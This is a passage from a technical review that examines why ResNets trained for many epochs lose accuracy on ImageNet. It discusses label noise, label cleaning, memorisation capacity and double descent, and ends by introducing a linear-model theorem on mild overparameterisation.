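The method that Huang and colleagues used also gives an idea of how much harm noise has done by the time a network reaches its best epoch. It trains normally at first, for 60 epochs on CIFAR-10. After that, it updates the target for each image once per epoch:

new target = 0.9 × old target + 0.1 × current prediction.

If the network confidently predicts the same class for seven epochs in a row, and that class differs from the label, the prediction outweighs the label, whose weight has fallen to 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. The method also gives less weight to images whose targets are uncertain. It works because a partly trained network is often more accurate than the labels it trains on. With 40% of CIFAR-10's labels corrupted, about 60% of the training labels were correct, but ResNet-34 at its peak predicted the true labels of about 80% of the training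 images.

With 20% random labels on CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 reached 85.6% test accuracy with ordinary training and early stopping. It reached 94.1% from the same noisy labels when the targets were updated, so early stopping left it at least 8.5 points below the accuracy it could have reached.

This supports the earlier doubt about Wen and colleagues' best-epoch test. On noisy data, the drop from the best epoch to the last can greatly understate the total harm. The same could be true of the ImageNet runs, although the small gain from Huang's method on the original labels suggests that the unmeasured harm there is much smaller.

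### Human mistakes and random ones

Human labelling errors, unlike random label flips, depend on the image. For example, people mislabel a truck when it looks like a car. To measure the difference this makes, Wei and colleagues trained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10N, which has human labels, and on synthetic copies. Each copy had the same rate of errors from one class to another as the human labels, such as trucks labelled as automobiles, but the mislabelled images were chosen at random.

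| CIFAR-10N version | Labels that differ from the original | Test accuracy, human noise | Test accuracy, synthetic noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0% | 92.9% | |
| Majority vote of three workers | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| One worker's labels | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

The last column is the sum of the published gap and the accuracy with human noise. Human label errors at a 9% rate lowered accuracy by about five points, while synthetic errors at the same rate lowered it by less than one.

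A likely reason is that human mistakes fall on similar images. If workers label trucks seen from the front as "automobile", the network learns to misclassify new images like them. Synthetic errors are spread over trucks of every kind, so the correct labels on similar images outnumber them and have more effect on what the network learns. Wei and colleagues also found that networks became highly confident in human mistakes more easily than in synthetic ones.

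If 9% human label noise lowers test accuracy by 5.1 points, then at the same rate CIFAR-10's own 0.5% of label errors should lower it by about 0.3 points, or 30 test images out of 10,000. The flat curve on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't prove that memorising wrong labels is harmless there, because the dataset may contain too few of them to have a noticeable effect.

The same calculation for ImageNet gives 3.3 points at an error rate of 5.83%, compared with 0.9 points from the experiment with random labels. Neither number is a forecast, because the accuracy lost to noise depends on the network, the number of classes and the length of training. The extra harm from human noise, compared with synthetic noise, may also shrink as the number of classes grows. On CIFAR-100, where 40.2% of the workers' labels were wrong, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 55.5% with human noise and to 56.7% with synthetic noise,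 a gap of only 1.2 points.

CIFAR-10N could be used to imitate ImageNet's label errors more closely than random flips do. An experimenter could take the majority-vote labels and restore the original label for about a third of the images where the two differ, which would give a training set with around 6% human errors. If ResNet-18 then deteriorated under the recipe that had produced a flat curve, ImageNet's error rate would be high enough to explain the contrast.

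### Why some experiments find that noise hardly matters

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, seem to contradict these findings. They trained a 101-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with ten randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one, and it still reached 85% accuracy. An 18-layer ResNet reached 70% on ImageNet with five random labels for each correct one. Both experiments used far more label noise than flipping 20% of labels would add.

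Their noise differs from Wen's in an important way. They did not replace any correct labels. Every image kept its correct label and also appeared again, on average α times, with labels drawn at random. With m classes, the correct class therefore receives an average share of

(1 + α/m) / (1 + α)

of all the labels attached to an image, while each other class receives (α/m)/(1 + α). On CIFAR-10 with α = 10, that is 18.2% for the correct class and 9.1% for each of the others. On ImageNet with α = 5, it is 16.8% against less than 0.1%.

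These shares are averages, and the labels on a single image can be quite different. With α = 5 on ImageNet, an image typically has its correct label once and about five wrong ones once each, so no label is more common than the others. With α = 10 on CIFAR-10, some wrong class often outnumbers the correct one by chance. The correct class is reliably the most common only when a network combines the labels of many similar images. Memorising is also harder than in Wen's experiment, where each flipped image has a single wrong label that a network can fit completely, because no network can fit several contradictory labels for the same image.

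Rolnick and colleagues worked out what their noise amounts to when a batch is large enough for the random labels to average out. If p_k is the probability the network gives to class k, the loss on an image is proportional to

−log p_correct − (α/m) × Σ_k log p_k.

This is the label-smoothing loss with a strength of α/(1 + α), which is 0.91 when α is 10, compared with the usual 0.1. Averaged this way, the noise weakens the signal but doesn't change which answer is best.

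Repetition is at most part of the explanation. A smaller experiment used 2,500 correctly labelled handwritten digits and took the randomly labelled examples either from the same 2,500 images or from other ones. Accuracy was essentially the same in both cases. The number of correct labels mattered more. To reach 90% accuracy on digits, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were fifty. Replacing labels, as Wen's and Luo's teams did, both adds wrong labels and removes correct ones.

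They also tried four learning rates at every noise level and kept the best one, which was generally lower when there was more noise. Their main results are the resulting accuracies, which don't show whether a network got worse during training. The noise also did some harm. The 70% on ImageNet is top-5 accuracy, and Luo and colleagues' larger ResNet-50 scored 93% on that measure with the original labels. "Robust" here means that a network still learns something useful, so a robust network could still lose one or two points of accuracy late in training.

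Two of their other results are more directly relevant to ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, adding randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100 did only half as much damage as adding randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images, and adding randomly labelled static did none. If the same is true of ImageNet, the roughly 5% of its images that show no ImageNet class may be less harmful than images of one class labelled as another. On handwritten digits, the network tolerated noise that favoured easily confused classes, as long as the correct label remained the most common one. The wrong labels in that test depended only on an image's class, as in Wei and colleagues' synthetic copies, and not on what the particular image looked like, so the result may not contradict Wei's finding, although it appears to.

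### Removing suspect labels from ImageNet

Beyer and colleagues cleaned ImageNet's training set with BiT-L, a large network that had also been trained on images outside ImageNet. They split the training images into ten equal parts. For each part, they trained BiT-L on the other nine and removed the held-out images whose given labels disagreed with its predictions. Because BiT-L had not been trained on the held-out labels, it could not have memorised them. About 90% of the training set remained.

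They separately replaced the usual cross-entropy with a *sigmoid loss*, the kind of yes-or-no loss that Wightman and colleagues later used. The sigmoid loss allows the network to be confident of both "desk" and "monitor", which it can't be under the usual loss because the probabilities of all classes must add up to 1.

They trained three ResNets with each change and with both together. The table gives the change in accuracy between 270 and 900 epochs, in percentage points.

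| Training | ResNet-50, original labels | ResNet-101, original labels | ResNet-152, original labels | ResNet-50, ReaL | ResNet-101, ReaL | ResNet-152, ReaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | −1.0 | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.3 | −1.7 | −1.5 |
| Sigmoid loss | −0.9 | −0.9 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.5 | −1.6 |
| Cleaned data | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Both | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

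Cleaning removed between half and two-thirds of the decline in every case. It also helped more the longer the networks trained. For ResNet-50, the gain was 0.4 points after 90 epochs, 0.9 after 270 and 1.5 after 900. For ResNet-152, it was 0.6, 1.3 and 1.9 points. Most of the harm from the removed images therefore came late in training, as one would expect if it came from memorising them.

Only ResNet-50 with both changes became more accurate on the original labels, and its ReaL accuracy still fell from 84.3% to 84.1%. ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 still got worse on both sets of labels. They have more parameters, so they may have fitted more of whatever label errors remained in the cleaned data.

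Some of what remained was probably label noise. BiT-L had trained on ImageNet's labels, including the wrong ones. If the labelling process made the same mistake in hundreds of images, BiT-L could have learned it and predicted the same wrong labels, so the filter would have kept those images. The filter should therefore catch isolated errors better than systematic ones. It also could not detect that an image was missing a second label if BiT-L predicted the first.

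The sigmoid loss raised accuracy by a few tenths of a point on most schedules but hardly affected the decline. This does not show that incomplete labels contribute little to the decline, because the loss does not supply the missing labels. A photograph of a desk and a monitor that is labelled only "desk" still trains the network to predict that no monitor is present. A proper test would add the missing labels to the training images and repeat the 270-epoch and 900-epoch runs.

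### Removing images during training

In the first version of their paper, Wen and colleagues used a network's own predictions to filter its training data. They trained ResNet-101 on ImageNet normally until epoch 89. From then on, they dropped images whose label was not among the network's top five predictions. For comparison, they continued training a copy of the network on all the images.

Validation accuracy fell in the copy. In the filtered run it no longer fell, and it stayed above its level when filtering began. The same thing happened on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped, where filtering started from epoch 132 and removed every image whose label differed from the network's prediction.

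Accuracy on the full training set, including the dropped images, kept rising too. They interpret this as the network correcting some of its own mistakes. It also suggests that some of the dropped ImageNet images had correct labels, because a network that no longer trains on an image can come to match its label only by learning from other images, which is easiest when the label is right.

Filtering might also stop a decline simply because it makes the updates smaller. Images the network has not yet fitted have the largest losses and contribute much of the gradient. Without them, the network stays close to where it was at epoch 89, so filtering is partly a gentler form of early stopping. The network did still learn something, since validation accuracy increased, but a fair comparison would also include a run with a much lower learning rate.

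### Mislabelled images or hard ones?

Both filters pick out images whose labels don't match a network's output, which can happen because the label is wrong or because the image is difficult. Wen and colleagues call the images they dropped "hard data points". An unusual but correctly labelled photograph, such as a dog in a costume, is the sort of image that both filters would remove.

Northcutt and colleagues' procedure flagged 5,440 ImageNet images as possible label errors, but workers upheld the original label for 2,524 of them, or 46%. For the flagged CIFAR-10 images, they upheld 80% of the labels. One image whose label they upheld was a view of a runway from inside a cockpit, correctly labelled as an airplane.

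BiT-L is more accurate than the ResNet-50 that produced those ImageNet flags, so it probably removed a smaller proportion of good labels. Beyer and colleagues found that when the best networks disagreed with an original label, annotators on average preferred the network's answer. But the filter removed about 10% of the training set, and the available counts don't show how many of those labels were bad. If 5.83% of training labels are bad, as in the validation set, then at least four in ten of the removed images had acceptable labels, even if the filter caught every bad one. If the higher ReaL figure is more accurate, nearly all the removed labels could have been bad.

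Replacing labels instead of removing images runs into the same difficulty. Huang and colleagues corrupted 40% of the labels, then checked how many of their updated targets matched the original labels. The match was 94.6% on CIFAR-10 but only 81.1% on ImageNet. Some of the mismatches may be improvements, since the original labels also contain errors. But a network's predictions are a poorer guide to which labels are wrong on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

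The filter also passes on some of what BiT-L learned from other images, because it keeps the examples whose labels are consistent with the stronger network's predictions. A ResNet trained on the cleaned set might benefit from that selection even if every original label had been correct.

To separate mislabelled images from hard ones, people would have to check the roughly 128,000 images that the filter removes. If each image needed one annotation task, the check would take about three and a half times as many tasks as the ReaL project's 37,988. The annotators would sort the images into those with a wrong label, those with several correct labels, and those with a single correct label that are difficult. An experimenter could then train the same ResNet for 270 and 900 epochs, with the same recipe, on several versions of ImageNet.

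| Version of the training set | Expected if wrong labels cause the decline | Expected if hard images cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels corrected, every image kept | Decline shrinks | Decline stays |
| Hard, correctly labelled images removed | Decline stays | Decline shrinks |
| The same number of images removed at random | Decline stays | Decline stays |

Correcting labels is a better test than deleting images, because the photographs, the size of the dataset and the number of updates all stay the same. The random removal is needed for comparison, because a smaller training set can itself change how quickly a network overfits. If correcting the wrong labels and removing the hard images each reduced the decline by about half, wrong labels and hard images would both be part of the cause. The cleaned runs that Beyer and colleagues published are compatible with any of these outcomes.

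## Dataset size, network capacity and the effort needed to memorise

ImageNet has almost 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, but ResNet-50 has only 2.3 times as many parameters as the adapted ResNet-18. Ordinary networks can still memorise nearly all of ImageNet, and the number of times each image must be repeated in training does not seem to grow with the dataset. If a larger dataset does harm, the more likely reason is that it leaves the network little spare capacity, so that fitting the last few labels distorts its predictions on other images.

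### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much networks can memorise by replacing every training label with a random one that stayed the same throughout training. The table gives results without augmentation, weight decay or dropout. Inception is a convolutional design that applies filters of several sizes side by side, and Inception V3 has roughly 25 million parameters.

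| Network | Training set | Parameters per image | Training accuracy on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | CIFAR-10 | 33 | 100% |
| Small AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 28 | 99.82% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | 35 | 100% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 24 | 99.34% |
| Inception V3 | ImageNet | about 20 | 95.20% |

Accuracy on new images stayed at chance level. Zhang and colleagues had reused the settings chosen for true labels, and thought some tuning would probably bring training accuracy on ImageNet with random labels to 100%. Weight decay lowered this accuracy to 87.81%. On CIFAR-10, weight decay stopped the small AlexNet from fitting random labels at all.

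ResNet-50 has about 20 parameters per ImageNet image, so it is probably large enough to memorise most of the dataset. But the experiment with random labels does not show how much a network memorises when the labels are true, because the network can then predict most labels from other images. Augmentation would have made the random labels harder to fit.

In theory, much smaller networks could memorise these datasets. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any chosen output for each of n examples with d input values. For ImageNet at 224×224 pixels in colour, that comes to 2.7 million weights, about a tenth of ResNet-50. *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (2018) shows that the number of hidden units needed grows only like √n, so ImageNet, with 26 times as many images as CIFAR-10, requires about five times as many units. These proofs show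 that suitable weights exist, but not that ordinary training would find them.

Zhang and colleagues trained Inception V3 on ImageNet with true labels and no augmentation, and recorded both the best accuracy during training and the final accuracy.

| Weight decay | Final training accuracy | Best validation accuracy | Final validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 99.53% | 63.16% | 59.80% |
| Yes | 90.60% | 72.57% | 67.18% |

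Validation accuracy on ImageNet fell by 3.4 and 5.4 points, far more than could come from picking a best epoch that scored high by chance. On CIFAR-10, stopping early brought no benefit. Wen and colleagues reported the same contrast between the datasets for ResNets six years later. The ImageNet run with weight decay lost more than five points even though it still misclassified over 9% of its training images at the end. A network can therefore deteriorate on ImageNet well before it interpolates, which the 500-epoch run had left uncertain.

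The small Inception network had 33 parameters per CIFAR-10 image, not many more than Inception V3's 20 on ImageNet. Only one deteriorated, so parameters per image are unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, differences in the networks' designs and training settings weaken the comparison.

### Double descent

In the traditional picture, test error falls as a model grows and captures more of the real pattern, then rises as the model starts to fit noise in the data. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) found that the error often falls a second time, a pattern they called double descent. The error peaks near the *interpolation threshold*, the size at which the model can only just fit all its training data, and falls again in larger models.

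A model just large enough to fit every training label has essentially one setting of its parameters that does so, and fitting the wrong labels distorts its predictions on other examples. A larger model can fit the same labels in many ways, and training tends to find one of the smoother ones, which distorts those predictions less.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, extended the idea to modern networks. Instead of counting parameters, they defined the *effective model complexity* of a training procedure:

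EMC = the largest n for which the average training error on n examples is at most ε.

"Deep Double Descent" defines effective model complexity (EMC) as the largest number of training examples that a training procedure can fit with an average training error of at most ε, and it uses ε = 0.1 as a rule of thumb. EMC depends on the labels and the training recipe as well as the network, and it grows with the number of epochs. The paper hypothesises that raising EMC lowers test error if EMC is far below or far above the number of training examples, but may lower or raise it if the two are close.

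To test this, they varied the width of ResNet-18. The four stages had k, 2k, 4k and 8k filters, and the standard network has k = 64. They trained each version for 4,000 epochs with data augmentation, using Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter.

| Dataset | Random labels added | Peak in test error as width grows? | Second fall in test error during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
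| CIFAR-10 | none | no, a plateau | no |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100 | none | yes | no |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |

On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, test error levelled off around the threshold and then fell. The number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width k, so a ResNet-18 with k = 19 has about 20 parameters per CIFAR-10 image, the same ratio as ResNet-50 on ImageNet. That ratio evidently does not produce a peak in error when nearly all the labels are correct. However, this compares networks of different widths at the end of training, so a narrow network could still have had a slightly lower error at an earlier epoch.

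Test error peaked on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, even without added label noise. This complicates any explanation based purely on label noise. Nakkiran and colleagues suspect that random labels are only a proxy for a task that is hard for the network to represent. If a fixed but very complicated rule scrambled the labels, a perfect classifier could still exist, but the labels would be equivalent to noise for the network. CIFAR-100 probably also has more label errors of its own than CIFAR-10, so its peak does not show whether label noise or task difficulty matters more.

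The same reasoning applies to training time, since each further epoch raises effective model complexity (EMC). With 20% random labels on CIFAR-10, the test error of a large ResNet-18 fell, rose as the network approached interpolation, and fell again. A medium-sized network could only just fit its training set, and its test error fell and then rose. Very small networks never reached interpolation, and their test error kept falling.

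Wen and colleagues saw a second fall in error in wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the labels flipped, but not in their 500-epoch ImageNet run. ResNet-50 on ImageNet therefore resembles the medium-sized network, though it may also have needed longer training to show a second fall. The CIFAR-10 runs lasted eight times as many epochs but made fewer parameter updates (about 1.6 million, compared with 2.5 million on ImageNet).

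In Beyer and colleagues' 900-epoch runs on ImageNet, accuracy rose from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 and again to ResNet-152. If these networks were close to a peak in test error, the larger ones might have done worse than the smaller ones after such long training. Three sizes are too few to rule out a peak elsewhere, and the networks differ in depth rather than width. Nakkiran and colleagues ran no ImageNet experiments, so nobody has located the threshold for that dataset by their method.

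Their experiments show how a larger dataset could do harm. Additional training images generally lowered the whole error curve, but also moved its peak towards larger networks. A network that was well above the threshold on a small dataset could therefore be close to it on a larger one. For some sizes of a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, four times as many images brought no improvement. Some translation networks got worse when the training set grew from 4,000 to 18,000 sentences. They never saw more data do harm when they stopped training at the best epoch.

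Researchers disagree about how common double descent is outside such experiments. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) attributes a well-known example on handwritten digits to a change in how the networks were initialised at the threshold, but still finds double descent on CIFAR images when all the networks are initialised by the same method. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally does not appear when researchers compare language models or vision transformers of increasing size, possibly because early stopping and similar measures remove it.

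### How many parameters does a label need?

Whether ResNet-50 has more parameters than it needs to fit ImageNet depends on whether they are compared with the number of images or with the number of images times the number of classes (n × K). Belkin and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on 4,000 handwritten digits in 10 classes. Its interpolation threshold, the size at which it could fit the training data exactly, was about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units, which matches n × K. By this rule, they estimated that a network might need a billion parameters to interpolate ImageNet. They concluded that the traditional U-shaped curve of test error against network size describes ImageNet better, while large networks on small datasets are far above the threshold.

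Another approach is to count the information in the labels. A random label from K equally likely classes contains log₂K bits, which is about 3.3 bits on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet.

| Ratio | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 on ImageNet | CIFAR-10 ratio ÷ ImageNet ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters per image, p/n | 223 | 20 | 11 |
| Parameters per bit of random label, p/(n log₂K) | 67 | 2.0 | 34 |
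| Parameters per image and class, p/(nK) | 22 | 0.02 | 1,100 |

All three ratios are lower for ResNet-50 than for ResNet-18, but only p/(nK) falls below one for ResNet-50. Networks can still classify nearly all of ImageNet's training images correctly with p/(nK) far below one. Inception V3, with about 25 million parameters, fitted 99.5% of the true labels and 95% of random ones, and the ResNet-18 that Zielinski and colleagues trained fitted every true label with fewer than 12 million.

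This is probably because Belkin and colleagues trained with squared error. Reaching zero error requires each of the K outputs to match a specific number for each of the n images, which gives n × K conditions. Classifying an image correctly only requires the labelled class to have the highest output. The rule may still be useful for judging how exactly a network can fit its targets, but it is far too strict for judging how many labels the network can get right.

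Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2018), in *Déjà Vu*, tested the information count directly. They trained networks to tell n chosen images from a pool of N = 15 million others. Recording which images were chosen takes about

n log₂(N/n) + n/ln 2 bits,

and they assumed that a network can store roughly one bit per parameter. The networks' accuracy dropped around the predicted limit, but gradually rather than suddenly. One with 300,000 parameters could recognise 20,000 images with 90% accuracy, a task that takes about 220,000 bits. Mirroring the images and shifting them by up to a pixel halved that number to 10,000.

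If a network can store one bit per parameter, memorising random labels for all of ImageNet would use about half of ResNet-50's capacity, while memorising random labels for CIFAR-10 would use 1.5% of ResNet-18's. Real labels need less capacity because the network can predict most of them from shared patterns. On this estimate, ResNet-50 can memorise ImageNet, but with much less capacity to spare than ResNet-18 has on CIFAR-10.

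### Measured capacity

Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, measured a network's capacity as the largest sample of training images it could fit perfectly. They increased the sample size until the network failed, each time drawing a new random sample and training from scratch until the loss stopped falling. They also checked that the loss had reached a minimum, so that they would not mistake a run cut short for a lack of capacity. If the network misclassified any training image, they tried three more times. They used neither augmentation nor weight decay in the main experiments.

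Most networks could fit far fewer examples than they had parameters. Only convolutional networks trained with true labels on ImageNet-20MS (a set of 20 million artificial images in ten classes) could fit more images than they had parameters. With random labels, networks could fit far fewer examples, and that number grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

Among the real image datasets tested, small fully connected and convolutional networks had the highest capacity on handwritten digits and the lowest on ImageNet. ResNet-50 may therefore be closer to its limit than one would expect from its 20 parameters per image, although the measurements did not include ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet dataset.

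One experiment varied the number of classes by merging those of CIFAR-100 at random while keeping the images the same. More classes made the images harder to fit with true labels but easier to fit with random ones. Random labels probably became easier because the network had to put fewer unrelated images in each class. Neither n × K nor the information count predicts this. Because the number of classes has opposite effects in the two cases, a formula that uses only the number of images, classes and parameters cannot be right for both true and random labels.

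Convolutional networks could fit fewer correctly labelled images at higher resolution, even with the same number of parameters. ImageNet has more classes and larger images than CIFAR-10, so each image probably uses more of a network's capacity. Weight decay and label smoothing also reduced capacity.

The difference between a network's capacity for true labels and its capacity for random ones was more informative about generalisation than either capacity alone. Networks with a larger relative difference had smaller generalisation gaps, with a correlation of −0.93 for convolutional networks and −0.87 for fully connected ones. A network that can fit many more true labels than random ones is evidently using patterns that carry over to new images.

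Larger networks do not necessarily learn more complicated rules. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) estimates how many parameters a network effectively uses to make a prediction, and finds that on new CIFAR-10 images this number need not grow with the network. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) finds that past the threshold, larger versions of ResNet-18 fit the training data about equally well but can be compressed further. Both findings help explain why having 223 parameters per CIFAR-10 training image does not make ResNet-18 perform worse.

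### How many repetitions does memorising take?

If memorising an image took many more repetitions in a large dataset, 500 epochs on ImageNet might amount to less training than 200 on CIFAR-10. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) measured how many repetitions this took with true labels, random labels and random pixels. They trained small convolutional networks of eight widths, each with three convolutional layers and one hidden layer, on subsets of CIFAR-10 ranging from 3,125 to 50,000 images. Training stopped when the network had fitted every label, or after 100 epochs.

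Every run was repeated under two policies for batch size and learning rate. In one, both stayed fixed, so a larger dataset meant more updates per epoch. In the other, both grew in proportion to the dataset, so the number of updates per epoch stayed about the same.

For each kind of data, the width needed to memorise a training set, plotted against the set's size n on logarithmic scales, followed a nearly straight line. The required width therefore grows approximately as nˢ, where s is the slope of the line. The number of parameters in these networks grows roughly with the square of the width, so the number needed to memorise the set grows roughly as n²ˢ.

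| Training data | Slope s, fixed batches | Slope s, scaled batches | Growth in parameters, fixed batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.6 | n^0.4 to n^0.8 |
| Random labels | 0.4 | 0.35 to 0.48 | n^0.8 |
| Random pixels | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.54 to 0.93 | n^1.0 to n^1.4 |

If the fixed-batch slopes still held at the size of ImageNet, a training set 26 times as large would need about 13 times as many parameters with random labels, and between 4 and 13 times as many with true ones. These increases are larger than the 2.3-fold difference in parameters between the two ResNets, but ResNet-18 already has far more parameters than it needs on CIFAR-10. Because training was limited to 100 epochs, the frontier also partly measures speed, and a narrow network might have fitted its training set with more time.

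Attri and Guth then followed the networks with four times the basic width, which have about 10 million parameters. The number of epochs to reach 95% training accuracy closely followed

t₉₅(n) = a + b/n.

This is also the number of presentations per image. With fixed batches, a was 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels, while b was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three cases. Taking b as 75,000, the formula gives:

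| Training images | True labels | Random labels | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,125 | 34 | 59 | 53 |
| 12,500 | 16 | 41 | 35 |
| 50,000 | 12 | 36 | 31 |

With true labels, each image needed fewer presentations in a larger dataset. This is expected, because each new image also helps the network learn the others. The number also fell with random labels and random pixels, where an image carries no information about the others. Attri and Guth conclude that networks do not memorise images independently of each other, but they do not identify the mechanism.

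A fixed start-up phase could produce the same curve. Multiplying the formula by *n* gives *an* + *b* presentations in total, so *b* corresponds to about 75,000 presentations, or 700 updates, whatever the size of the dataset. A network may need those updates to reach a state from which it can fit anything, which would explain why *b* is nearly the same for all three kinds of data. With scaled batches, the number of updates per epoch doesn't grow with the dataset, but the learning rate does, so the network would still get through this phase in fewer epochs on a larger dataset. Random pixels were an exception, as networks trained on them with scaled batches failed to memorise the three largest sets within 100 epochs, perhaps because the high learning rate made training unstable.

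Arpit and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, that more examples make memorising slower, especially when some of the inputs are noise. The two results are compatible if training time is measured in updates. Under Attri and Guth's formula, increasing the number of randomly labelled images from 3,125 to 50,000 reduces the times each image must be presented from 59 to 36, but raises the number of updates from about 1,700 to 16,800.

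Results from larger networks also suggest that the number of epochs needed for memorisation does not rise with the size of the dataset. When Sablayrolles and colleagues trained ResNet-101 to recognise either 10,000 or 100,000 photographs, it needed about as many epochs for both. With mirrored images, it needed up to twice as many. Five hundred epochs should therefore be plenty for a ResNet to memorise many ImageNet labels, although strong augmentation could require many more. Attri and Guth ran each setting only once and warn against using their formula to extrapolate, so it can't provide a figure for ImageNet.

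More data can make natural images harder to memorise if a network isn't allowed to generalise. Badger (2022), in *Why Deep Learning Generalizes*, forced a small convolutional network to do this with an unusual loss. Whenever accuracy on a set of test images rose above roughly chance level, the program minimised

loss on training images − loss on test images,

and otherwise only the training loss. The network could therefore fit its training labels only in ways that did not carry over to the test images.

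Increasing the training set from about 2,500 to 10,000 images raised the number of epochs needed to overfit CIFAR-10 in this way, but lowered it for random noise. ResNet-18 showed the same trends. The noise result agrees with Attri and Guth's. The CIFAR-10 result does not contradict the fall they found with true labels, because only their networks were free to use shared patterns. Badger also enlarged the test set, so part of the extra difficulty may come from having more test images to get wrong.

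For natural images, a larger dataset makes the shared patterns easier to learn and pure memorisation harder. If anything, a ResNet trained on ImageNet should therefore rely less on memorisation than one trained on CIFAR-10.

To see how memorised labels affect predictions on new images, Attri and Guth also trained 20 networks from different starting points on the same random labels. The networks' predictions came to match on the training images, but on new images they became more confident and differed more. Networks trained on true labels mostly made matching predictions on new images too. The effect of memorising on new predictions thus depends heavily on the starting point, at least when all the labels are random.

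If the late harm on ImageNet is of this kind, averaging the predictions of several ResNets should remove part of it. Nakkiran and colleagues found that averaging helped considerably near the interpolation threshold. One could train several ResNet-50s for 500 epochs and compare their averaged predictions at the final epoch with those at the best epoch. If averaging almost removed the decline, the networks would be making different mistakes. If the decline stayed the same, they would have learned the same wrong patterns from the data.

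### Separating size from the other differences

On its own, a larger dataset should help a network, as it did in most of Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments. It should reduce accuracy only if it brings the network close to its interpolation threshold, and even there, test error with the original CIFAR-10 labels showed a plateau rather than a peak. Dataset size can therefore contribute to the contrast mainly in combination with another factor, such as wrong labels or a task that is hard to represent.

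A decline does not require a large dataset either, since Papyan and colleagues' DenseNet lost accuracy on CIFAR-100. The closest existing test of a smaller ImageNet is their ResNet-152, which was trained on less than half the usual number of images. Its accuracy still declined, but without a matching run on the full dataset, it is unclear whether using fewer images made the decline smaller.

A cleaner test would train ResNet-50 on several datasets with the same recipe, showing each image the same number of times. ImageNet could be cut to the size of CIFAR-10 by taking 50 images from every class, but this leaves very few examples of each. Taking all the images from 39 classes instead keeps the number of examples per class but makes the task easier. Neither cut alone isolates the effect of size, so the experiment also needs an enlarged dataset with few classes, such as ImageNet-20MS or CIFAR-5m,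 the artificial version of CIFAR-10.

| Training set | Images | Classes | Images per class | Parameters per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ImageNet | 1.28 million | 1,000 | about 1,280 | 20 |
| ImageNet, 50 images from each class | 50,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 511 |
| ImageNet, 39 whole classes | 50,000 | 39 | about 1,280 | 472 |
| ImageNet-20MS, small sample | 50,000 | 10 | 5,000 | 471 |
| ImageNet-20MS, large sample | 1.28 million | 10 | 128,000 | 18 |

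The two samples of ImageNet-20MS differ only in size. If having few parameters per image is enough to cause a decline, ResNet-50 should deteriorate on the large sample but not the small one. If having few parameters per image does harm only when labels are wrong, the difference should appear only after the experimenter flips about 5% of the labels in both samples.

For the two ImageNet cuts, the experimenter could also train a narrower ResNet-50 with about a million parameters, which would restore the ratio of 20 parameters per image. If the decline appeared with the narrow network but not with the full-width one, that would suggest limited capacity was the cause. If the full-width ResNet-50 got worse on 50 images per class, even with 511 parameters per image, a shortage of parameters could not be the reason.

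## The theory that label noise does harm when parameters per example are few

On CIFAR-10's original labels, a narrow ResNet with about 20 parameters per image showed no peak in test error. Wen and colleagues offer an explanation for why the same ratio might do harm on ImageNet. They proved that, in a simple linear model, a classifier with few parameters per example works with clean labels but not wrong ones. The mechanism is clear and agrees with an experiment on wider ResNets. But at ImageNet's ratio the model predicts far too little harm to measure, and ResNets with many more parameters per image have also got worse.

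### The model and the theorem

The model has two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each example is a list of p numbers,

x = yμ + ε,

where μ is a fixed signal and ε is random noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. The examples form two round clouds, one centred on μ and the other on −μ. Before training, a random process flips each label with probability ρ.

A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. It assigns the example to class +1 if the total, w·x, is positive, and to class −1 otherwise. There is one weight for each input number, so p is both the size of the input and the number of parameters.

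Wen and colleagues study mild overparameterisation, where the ratio r = p/n stays fixed above 1 as the number of training examples n grows. They also require the length of μ to be at least a constant times σ√(log n). This requirement changes little with dataset size, because √(log n) is 3.3 for CIFAR-10 and 3.7 for ImageNet.

A linear classifier with more parameters than examples can fit any labels, including flipped ones. Wen and colleagues train such a classifier by stochastic gradient descent, updating the weights after each example. As in Soudry's proof, long training moves the classifier towards the maximum-margin solution, the boundary furthest from the nearest training examples. Their theorem bounds the error on new, correctly labelled examples in three cases.

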